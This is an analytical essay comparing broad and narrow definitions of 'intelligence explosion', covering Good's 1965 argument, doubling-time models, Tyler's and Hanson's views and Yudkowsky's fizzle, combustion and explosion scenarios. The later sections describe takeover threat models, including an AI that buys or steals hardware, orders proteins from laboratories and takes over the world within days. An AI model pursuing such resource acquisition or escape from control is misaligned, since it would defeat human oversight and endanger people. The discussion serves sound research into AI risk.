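# Broad and narrow definitions of "intelligence explosion", and what turns on the choice

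## Good's 1965 argument and the points it left open

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better machines again, until their abilities far exceed those of people. The British statistician I. J. Good named the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). People now use the phrase for claims that have little in common. In the broad usage, an intelligence explosion is any self-reinforcing acceleration of technological progress, whoever or whatever drives it. In the narrow usage, it is fast recursive self-improvement by AI that begins without a gradual build-up. Tim Tyler uses the phrase broadly in his essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Read in the narrow sense, that title would make the far more dramatic claim that AI is already rapidly improving itself.

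### The argument in steps

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and he was not the first to expect machines to overtake people. Turing remarked in 1951 that machine thinking, once it had started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records in a timeline of early arguments. Good supplied a particular mechanism, and it fits into three steps:

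1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

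The first half of step 3 is stronger than it looks. People built the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to build something better than itself, unless people happened to reach the limit of what is possible on their first try. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument implicitly relies on a chain, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. The problem is that each machine in the chain can be better than its designer without being much better. Suppose the first scores 100 on some scale, the second scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before, giving 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine is then better than its designer, but none reaches 200.

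Good's argument needed a premise like the one the philosopher David Chalmers later called the "proportionality thesis", but Good did not state it. According to this thesis, an increase in the intelligence of the designers yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what they can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes it as the key issue.

### What Good did not settle

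In his famous paragraph, Good does not say how fast the intelligence explosion would be, how many projects would take part, what people would still do once it was under way, or where it would stop. He partly addresses each question in other remarks, made in 1965 and in two earlier papers.

In an endnote to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) uses "explosive" to mean far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. He expected fields such as medicine to make "giant strides every month". His definition compares progress with the past but sets no rate, so a science that moved at several times the previous record for a decade would arguably qualify.

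Good was more definite about the run-up to the explosion, though his view changed. Good (1959), a paper on artificial neurons written for IBM, already describes an "explosion" that begins when a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, starts designing a better one. He thought mechanical brains would probably not be really useful until they came near a critical size, in which case the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. By 1965 he expected an intermediate period in which people and machines working closely together would perform the best intellectual feats, well enough by about 1980 to attract large grants. But he still thought the last stretch would be short. If anyone could build a machine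 of ordinary human ability, he thought, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built "at double the cost".

Good did not have a firm view on the number of machines. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, and imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to connect themselves. He wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one or several would be "a matter of definition".

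People play a large part at the start of Good's story and almost none later. In his 1962 account, they educate the first machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it for a larger and more economical successor. In his 1965 account, ultraintelligent machines design all the later ones. Good does not make clear who would run the factories, and remarks only that a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

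Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling near the human level. If there were such a ceiling, he said, the main hope of an "explosive" development in the sciences and arts would lie with specially bred men and women. Good, who coined the term "intelligence explosion", was therefore willing to call progress explosive when people were driving it, which gives the broad usage a precedent in his own writing.

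Good was wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the century. These errors count against his estimate of the date but don't settle what such a machine would do.

### Feedback loops and recursive self-improvement

A system has a feedback loop when its output today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have one. The existence of a loop therefore matters much less than whether the gains keep feeding back into the system.

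Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses money to explain the difference. If someone who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond that pays $500 a year, their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If they reinvest the payments, and then the payments on the new bonds, the investment grows exponentially. The software equivalent of the single bond is a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) that optimises its own code. It then runs faster, but the extra speed does not help it find further optimisations.

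Good's argument involves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which help to make still better ones. Authors disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. Ord uses it for everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including loops whose gains quickly die out. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others reserve it for one that has fully automated that improvement. An AI that helps to write its successor's code meets Ord's definition, but that alone doesn't imply an explosion.

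The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that "recursive" can mean either a loop of factors that each strengthen the next or growth that accelerates, and that some of these loops never produce accelerating growth.

### Doubling times

The simplest way to tell whether growth is accelerating is to look at how long each doubling takes. If some measure of AI capability doubles every 12 months, it grows exponentially and reaches 1,024 times its starting level after ten years. Its proportional growth rate stays constant throughout, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means explosive.

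Now let each doubling take half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. However many terms one adds, the total never passes 24 months. The tenth doubling is complete with less than a day of the 24 months to spare, the next ten fit into what remains of that day, and at 24 months the model gives infinity. (This is the arithmetic of the machines that never reached 200, turned on its side. Halving gains run up against a ceiling, whereas halving times run up against a date.)

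Chalmers (2010) sets out an argument, which he traces to a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, for why the doubling time of processor speed would keep halving. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years, and human-level AI then takes over the design of processors. The AI designers run on the chips they design, so after one doubling they do two years' work in one year, and after another they do it in six months. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a designer can get faster without getting more intelligent.

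People can use a model whose curve goes to infinity without believing that real capabilities will, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it. Those who use such models claim that the curve fits well for a while, possibly across an enormous range of capabilities, until growth reaches some limit that the model omits.

### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

The halving depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something blocks the loop. Yudkowsky, who defends the possibility of an explosion, grants that many have questioned "Good's unquestionable".

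To illustrate the condition, suppose that machines do all the research, that they work twice as fast after each doubling of capability, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Research needed for each new doubling | Successive doubling times, in months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Accelerates, and reaches infinity at 24 months in the model |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
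| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slows down |

All of Good's premises can hold in any of these cases. Where the research triples each time, ultraintelligent machines exist, they design better machines, and people end up far behind. But progress gets slower and slower, and few would call that an explosion. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty of the research, which can't be inferred from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

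History gives some reason to doubt that an explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady progress has needed ever more research effort. But the researchers in those industries were people, whereas better AI can add to the research workforce itself, a direct feedback loop that those industries lacked. The historical record is enough to show that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but it doesn't rule out an explosion.

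Bottlenecks can slow progress even if ideas stay easy to find. If six months of every 12-month cycle go on experiments that better machines can't speed up, the cycle can never be shorter than six months. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power for experiments, and data among the possible bottlenecks. They also expect "growth spurts". If a system depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them, progress speeds up until the other accounts for nearly all the cost, and then progress stalls.

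### Takeoff and the two senses of "standing start"

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes a hard takeoff as quick and sudden and a soft one as gradual. It adds that people have used these terms in overlapping and shifting ways. Speed and continuity, for example, are different, since capabilities can rise without a single jump and still end up rising very fast. Takeoff also differs from recursive self-improvement, because human engineers might produce a sudden leap by ordinary means, and self-improvement might begin slowly.

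The "standing start" in the narrow usage is also ambiguous. It can mean that little acceleration comes beforehand, as in Good's 1959 picture of machines that are nearly useless until they approach a critical size. Or it can mean that the project which takes off has few resources relative to the world. Yudkowsky illustrates the second meaning with two contrasting scenarios. In one, any single AI is insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so the world's research drives progress in AI. In the other, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself pulls far ahead on its own. Each meaning can hold without the other, since a small project could outgrow everyone after a decade of worldwide acceleration, and the whole world economy could speed up abruptly with no small project in the lead. A definition that includes a standing start should therefore specify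 which meaning is required.

### Six points on which definitions differ

Most of the disagreement about what counts as an intelligence explosion comes down to how an author fills the gaps that Good left:

- What grows. It may be the intelligence of machines, their speed, their efficiency, or technology as a whole. Ord complains that several recent models track how efficiently AI uses computing power, and so describe an "efficiency explosion".
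- Which loop drives the growth. AI might improve its own algorithms, or design better chips, or earn money that pays for more computing power.
- How fast it goes, whether in calendar time, in comparison with the past, or by the shape of the curve.
- The starting point, including whether a standing start is necessary, and in which sense.
- The number of actors, from a single project to the whole economy.
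- The human role, from doing most of the research to doing none.

An author can be strict on one of these points and loose on another. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely", according to AISafety.info. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Their definition is about as strict as a definition can be on the shape of growth, but it leaves open how many actors are involved and what role humans play.

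## The broad usage, in which any self-reinforcing technological acceleration counts

In the broad usage, an intelligence explosion is any process in which technological progress feeds back into the means of making further progress and speeds up as a result. It doesn't matter whether people or machines do the thinking, how fast progress gets, or whether an ultraintelligent machine ever appears.

Ordinary exponential growth meets the second condition on a loose reading, since each year adds more than the year before. A stricter reading requires each doubling to take less time than the last.

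### Tyler's argument

The best statement of the broad view is Tim Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. His title invites an obvious objection: Good tied the explosion to an ultraintelligent machine, and there was no such machine in sight when Tyler wrote. Tyler replies that Good drew the line in the wrong place, and that his concept does not "carve nature at the joints". The argument has four premises:

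1. An explosion doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine. All it needs is an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm.
2. People and their machines together already form such a system, which Tyler calls "the man-machine symbiosis".
3. This system is already improving itself.
4. Machines will take over the remaining human work gradually, so no sudden explosion will begin later.

The first premise is logically right. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an explosion, which leaves open whether a less capable system could start one too. But in his argument, requiring ultraintelligence guaranteed a better designer than people. A system that can merely modify itself may gain very little by doing so, as with the self-optimising compiler.

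Some people would reject the second premise because individual human brains are not improving. Tyler calls this a fallacy, since networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and both the networks and the machines are improving. That seems fair, as a team with good simulation software can design things that no unaided person could. But if only human brains can do some of the work, they can still hold back the whole system, however much everything else improves.

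For the third premise, Tyler points out that no one could design a modern processor without computers. Software tools find errors, run tests and restructure programs without changing what the programs do. When he began programming, on a machine with 32 kilobytes of memory, he wrote in machine code and spent much of his time managing memory, which software now handles. These examples show that machines help to build machines, but not that progress is speeding up, because the work may be getting harder as quickly as the tools improve.

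Tyler's numbers cover a far longer period, starting with the Cambrian explosion 550 million years ago. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since then, while robot controllers double in processing power every year or two. At those rates, nervous systems have doubled about 37 times, growing by a factor of roughly 100 billion, and robot controllers could grow by the same factor in 37 to 73 years. But each series grows exponentially at a constant rate. The rate rises only when one switches from nervous systems to robot controllers, and the two series measure different things, size and processing power.

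The fourth premise has a gap. Tyler expects people to review the machines' code less and less often, and so to leave the loop without any sudden change. Suppose machines do their part of a research project almost instantly, so that the human part sets the pace. If people do half the work, the project runs twice as fast as an all-human one. If they do 2%, it runs 50 times as fast, and if they do 1%, 100 times. Now suppose the human share starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. The project speeds up by about 2% in the first year, but its speed doubles in the year the share drops from 2% to 1%. Tyler's answer to worries about a late jump is that progress will already be rapid by then. That is true in this example, but the project still gains more speed in that one year than in the previous 48 combined.

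### Accelerating change and intelligence explosion as separate schools

Tyler's essay conflates two ideas that Yudkowsky (2007) had tried to separate. Yudkowsky was writing about the "Singularity", a loose name for a future transition in which technology transforms the human condition. He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
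|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict that future, because doing so would take superhuman intelligence |
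| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that technology has made smarter will design further improvements to minds, which closes a loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, and progress surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099, they contradict the strong event-horizon claim, because they are trying to predict what minds smarter than their own will do. They also contradict the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which holds that research would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and progress would outpace Moore's law. These two strong claims also conflict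 with each other, because "it will surge to superintelligence" is a prediction about what happens after the horizon.

Compilers, processors and the internet are good evidence for the core claim about accelerating change. Tyler uses them to argue for an "intelligence explosion", a term that belongs to a different school. To connect the two, he cites Yudkowsky's remark that people with brain-computer interfaces could use their improved intelligence to design better interfaces. Tyler responds that people have had such interfaces for decades, in the form of keyboards, mice, eyes and hands. This argument works only if a keyboard makes its user more intelligent, not just more productive. Yudkowsky does not count a general speedup of technology as an intelligence explosion.

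The confusion extends well beyond these two writers. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature:

- accelerating change, with exponential or faster growth in technology
- self-improving technology, where better technology speeds up the development of still better technology
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop
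- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, such as AI succeeding humanity
- a crisis that growing complexity and interconnection bring on
- the inflexion point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find plausible

The broad usage combines the first two meanings and gives them the name of the third.

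Sandberg's survey also describes a case that even the broad usage excludes, because it involves no feedback or acceleration. In this model, which he calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People hardly notice the progress while machines are far below human level, then see them pass quickly through the narrow human range and beyond it. Superintelligence emerges, and the world might change completely.

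### How a wide sense of "intelligence" widens the explosion

The broad usage is easier to accept if "intelligence" has a wide meaning. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals, which depends on far more than thinking. Putting up a building takes cranes, steel and electricity as well as engineers, and all of these add to a society's ability to achieve its goals.

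In this wider sense, tools have always helped to make better tools, and superhuman abilities are not new, since computers already perform design calculations that no person could. Vinding concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. If the world suddenly had a million times as many agents writing software, chip production and energy would become the bottlenecks, and people and machines would have to advance the whole economy to get past them.

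Vinding and Tyler have much the same picture of people and machines improving each other, and they disagree more about whether to call it an explosion than about what has happened. Tyler says an explosion is already in progress. Vinding calls the process a "familiar dynamic" that has brought continued growth but hardly an abrupt explosion.

In 2011 Robin Hanson parodied the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion by imagining a "betterness explosion". Someone discovers the basics of a grand theory of betterness and uses it to improve their health, wealth, work ethic and skill at devising theories of betterness. After several rounds, they are so much better than everyone else that they can take over the world. Hanson objected that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. He argued that an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities,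 and that there is generally no quick way to improve them all except by removing something that impairs them all, such as the effects of a drug.

The parody is aimed at the idea of a lone AI that suddenly leaves everyone behind. It is not an objection to the broad usage, because Hanson would expect an economy to improve thousands of capabilities in thousands of places. As an argument about AI, the parody has held up only in part. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4 about four years apart, and in that time a single line of development went from essentially meaningless text to competent answers about science, law, history and coding. Many capabilities did improve together. But GPT-4 took roughly 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, a measure that combines raw computation with gains in efficiency, so the improvement was far from the result of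 a sudden insight.

### A century of progress in a decade

Those figures come from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about what rapid progress would do to society. They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They use "technological progress" broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances.

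To convey the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years from 1925 to 1935. Less than four years would separate the first nonstop flight across the Pacific from the first footprints on the moon. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. The people making the decisions would still think at normal speed.

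The case for expecting such a pace rests on a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year. Once AI contributed as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever had. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, roughly doubling each year. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold.

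One objection is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. They respond by raising the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which still leaves a wide margin, and they argue that slow fields can't hold back overall progress because it is an average. Mathematics and computer science might make up the difference even if medicine didn't advance. This is plausible, but it means that the claim of a century of progress in a decade depends on how one weighs different fields. If the decade produced several centuries' worth of mathematics but no new medicines, it would not feel much like a century of progress to a patient.

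MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* never defines an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Its conclusion comes closest, describing AI models that surpass the smartest people and then larger groups of people, while AI systems spread into thousands of niches across society. The paper more carefully defines a technology explosion as a large and sustained increase in society's rate of technological progress, and an industrial explosion as a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial expansion. The intelligence explosion leads to the technology explosion, which leads to the industrial explosion, which then supplies more power and chips for AI.

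This is close to the broad usage, but it requires AI to drive the process and drops the broad usage's requirement of self-reinforcement. They give only about even odds that AI research on AI software would produce accelerating progress, and one of their scenarios leaves out that loop and relies on greater scale, but they apply the phrase either way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's choice of definition shapes the preparations they recommend. They take seriously the risk that an AI might slip out of control while improving itself. If that were the only danger, the priority would be to align AI by giving it goals compatible with human interests. But they also worry about human institutions facing a century of new problems in a decade. They therefore want civil servants to have access to the best AI tools and governments to agree on rules for resources in space before anyone can grab them. They also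 call for research into what rights digital minds should have, and for keeping data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries.

They argue that some of this can't wait for a superintelligent adviser. Two rival powers that don't yet know which will win the race to superintelligence might agree to share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to make that agreement.

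Two of their other proposals assume that the explosion has not yet started, so they would make no sense if Tyler were right that it began long ago. One is to agree in advance on a "trigger point" that marks its start, for example when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. The other is to bring the start forward. If developers find more of the available software improvements now, fewer will remain for a sudden burst later, so the peak rate of change should be lower.

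### Steam engines, chip design and emulated brains

The Industrial Revolution meets both conditions of the broad usage, because machines helped to make better machines and economic growth rose to a new level. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson distinguishes such cases from lesser ones by whether they substantially change the growth rate of the world economy for long. He says that tools often improve one another in cycles, but that these bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have had such an effect. The transitions he mentions are those in which humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming.

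Hanson also describes a self-reinforcing loop that produced much less growth. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals, decades before most people used any of them. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. According to Hanson, a few key insights were not enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. So the team itself never grew rapidly, although its inventions contributed to a computer industry that did. Whether a loop counts as an explosion can therefore depend on whether one considers a single team or the whole world.

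Machines did no thinking in the Industrial Revolution, so "intelligence" applies to it only in the broad sense of an ability to achieve goals. Sandberg describes a growth model by the economist Michael Kremer that doesn't involve thinking machines either. In the model, a larger population has more people with good ideas, and the better technology they produce supports a larger population. Both grow faster and faster, reaching infinity at a definite date. Actual population growth fell below any such curve in the 1970s.

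Chip-design software is a harder case. Vinding quotes the engineer and writer Ramez Naam, who offers the chip maker Intel as an example of a self-improving superintelligence. Intel uses its faster chips to design the next generation, so its engineers can run more sophisticated simulations and leave more of the work to software. This is a real feedback loop, but Naam points out that Intel's growth has slowed in percentage terms, as it has at most large technology companies. Company growth isn't quite the right measure, since sales can flatten while chips keep improving. Still, chips that kept doubling in performance at a steady pace would be accelerating only on the loose reading, so Tyler's example of processor design supports his title only if exponential growth counts as acceleration.

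Under the broad usage, even a dramatic intelligence explosion doesn't require a superhuman mind. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world in which brain emulations do nearly all the work. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. An employer who needs another engineer copies one, so the workforce can grow as fast as factories can make computers, and the extra workers can build more factories. Sandberg also concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied.

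Hanson has suggested that an economy no longer held back by the slow growth of human labour might double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. An economy growing by 3% a year takes 23 years to double. Yet no emulation would have to be cleverer than the person it came from. Hanson can therefore expect explosive growth while rejecting a "local" explosion, in which one small project overtakes the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he does so. On the strict reading, the explosion would consist only of the change from slow growth to fast, because growth would be exponential again once the economy had settled into monthly doublings.

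### Whether the usage fits almost everything

The main objection to the broad usage is that nearly every technology seems to qualify. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library. It also helped Xerox's own employees work faster, which presumably sped up the development of the next photocopier. This positive feedback loop ended almost immediately, but if any such loop were enough, the history of technology would include a great many intelligence explosions. Tyler comes close to accepting this. He traces the current explosion back to the evolution of the first brains, and treats it as part of a "technology explosion" that is another name for evolution. On that account, the explosion has been happening for hundreds of millions of years, so we learn almost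 nothing about the next ten years from being told that it is happening now.

The reply is that the broad usage is meant to describe continuous change. Machines have been overtaking people in one domain after another for decades. Tyler expects this to continue, because machines' strengths and weaknesses are so unlike ours that they will never reach human level in everything at once. Anyone who waits for a clear threshold may therefore wait too long. MacAskill and Moorhouse share this worry, since a series of modest advances may never produce agreement that something serious is happening. But they would choose a threshold in advance, while Tyler would do without one.

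A continuous process can still have a threshold. Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on how many further events each event triggers. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself, before the process dies out. At 0.99 the total is 100. At 1.01, the improvements can keep multiplying until something in the system changes. A gradual rise from 0.99 to 1.01, with no visible jump, can therefore change the outcome completely. Tyler may well be right that Good's ultraintelligent machine doesn't mark the natural boundary, but there could still be one elsewhere. Machines help to build machines on both sides of such a boundary, so examples of this can't show which side we are on.

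The strict reading answers the objection better than the appeal to continuity does. It requires the growth of technology as a whole to keep accelerating for some time, which excludes the photocopier but not the Industrial Revolution. But the claim that an explosion is already happening then needs evidence about growth rates, which Tyler doesn't provide. World economic growth, a crude measure of technological progress, averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. Vinding cites recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware as reasons to doubt that a growth explosion is coming. So when Tyler wrote, someone could have accepted the broad definition and still denied that an intelligence explosion was happening.

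## The narrow usage, in which AI improves itself fast from a standing start

Under the narrow usage, an intelligence explosion has to meet three conditions. AI has to drive the loop, with each improvement in AI bringing about the next. The rise has to be fast on a human timescale. It also has to begin from a standing start, which can mean little acceleration beforehand, a small project, or both. The Industrial Revolution and decades of computer-aided chip design, which arguably qualify under the broad usage, fail the first condition.

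The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a "seed AI" that is advanced enough, and easy enough to modify, to create a smarter version of itself. That version does the same, each cycle is faster than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Bostrom contrasts this with a more gradual transition. His scenario doesn't require a standing start in either sense, since a seed AI might belong to the richest company in the world and might appear after years of rapid progress.

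Other descriptions are much narrower. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes a scenario that was common a decade or two earlier, especially in Yudkowsky's work, in which a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. "Foom" is a nickname for such a rise. In Hanson's version, from the passage of *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, a single AI and its small supporting team have resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find one big innovation in AI software, which quickly leads to several more. Soon the AI is better than the rest of the world put together at innovating, or at stealing, and it takes over the world within days to months.

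| Description | What drives the rise | How fast | Little acceleration beforehand | Small project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A seed AI that improves itself | Weeks or hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hanson, on a view he rejects | One AI with a small team | Days to months | Not stated | Required |
| *Foom & Doom 1* | Recursive self-improvement | Days to perhaps months | Required, since the system starts out unimpressive | Required |
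| Yudkowsky | One AI or many, reinvesting their gains | Fast relative to human experience | Expected | Expected |

The strictest versions are descriptions of a position that people associate with Yudkowsky, but his own definition is looser than either of them.

### Why fast economic growth doesn't qualify

Yudkowsky begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by separating his subject from general speedups in the economy or in technology, such as Hanson's economy of brain emulations. He considers Hanson's scenario a different subject, however startling its growth, because Hanson's equations include no mind smarter than any living person, and therefore none that might invent a still smarter one.

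Yudkowsky thinks the effect of a fixed amount of computing power would depend heavily on whether it was used to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. He informally ranks better-designed minds as the most helpful, followed by larger or faster ones, then more minds. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true. Similarly, a hundred people can't necessarily finish in one year what ten people would finish in ten. As for design, human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual output. An estimate that counts only extra workers should therefore be too low.

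In reply to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible. Yudkowsky concedes that he can offer only a direction, not figures. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that greater numbers can't always make up for quality, but we can't infer from it how much improvement on the human design is possible.

### Fermi's reactor and the importance of delay

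Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction draws on the first artificial one, which Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The key number is k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. The threshold between dying out and growing is again 1.

Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite bricks would reach the critical point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. While his team added the 57th, rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction back. The team then drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each step, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi had the rod drawn out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings had increased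 it by a factor of about 16,000.

The value of k that day was only 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double, and the speed of the reaction depended on how long a generation lasted. About 0.6% of the neutrons are delayed, because they come from the later breakdown of the fission products. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which come straight from the fission, k was 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Growth therefore depended on the delayed neutrons, which slowed it down. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, and a thousandfold rise would have taken one second instead of 20 minutes.

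For AI, the delay is the time it takes to turn one improvement into the next. An AI that rewrites its own code or rents more servers can reinvest its gains almost at once, whereas one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Small gains can add up to more than a large one if they compound quickly enough. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100 times the stake after a year with one that returns 1.001 times the stake after an hour. With constant reinvestment, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI trying to improve as fast as possible would therefore choose software changes for as long as they were available.

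Yudkowsky does not intend the reactor as evidence that AI will undergo an intelligence explosion. He also points out that a rational agent will look for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't push a cadmium rod back out.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky uses k to sort three views about what happens when an AI reinvests its gains.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so the return on work is only its logarithm. In base 10, 1,000 units of work return 3. Adding those 3 to the original 1,000 raises the return to about 3.0013, and the next round adds less than a millionth. People could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would accomplish little more than one, and hiring people would be cheaper. Life would go on much as before for centuries.

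In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, even though many clever people reinvest their discoveries, and on this view there is no reason for AI to behave differently from people. As AI takes over more of the economy's mental work, growth rises smoothly to a much higher rate, with the economy perhaps doubling in between a month and a year. The upheaval is unprecedented, but people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, without claiming that Hanson has endorsed the description.

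In the third case, the "intelligence explosion", prompt k is far above 1. The first AI to get sustained returns improves its software and buys or steals access to far more hardware. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories and then faster processors. Predicting protein structures has since turned out not to require a superintelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program built by people, largely solved that problem in 2020.

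Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high k is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take natural selection ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. Natural selection also could not use the brains it had produced to plan the next improvement, as an AI could. People have never been able to invest the profits of agriculture, science or computing in faster neurons, so the moderate growth of human economies may be a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve.

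I find this more persuasive against a fizzle at human level than as a case for any particular speed.

The fossil record is hard to quantify, as Yudkowsky admits, and the steps that are hard for engineers may differ from those that were hard for evolution. The increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 partly supports the fizzle view, since it fits the premise that further progress requires steeply increasing resources, but the resulting gain was substantial.

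### Bottleneck or breakthrough

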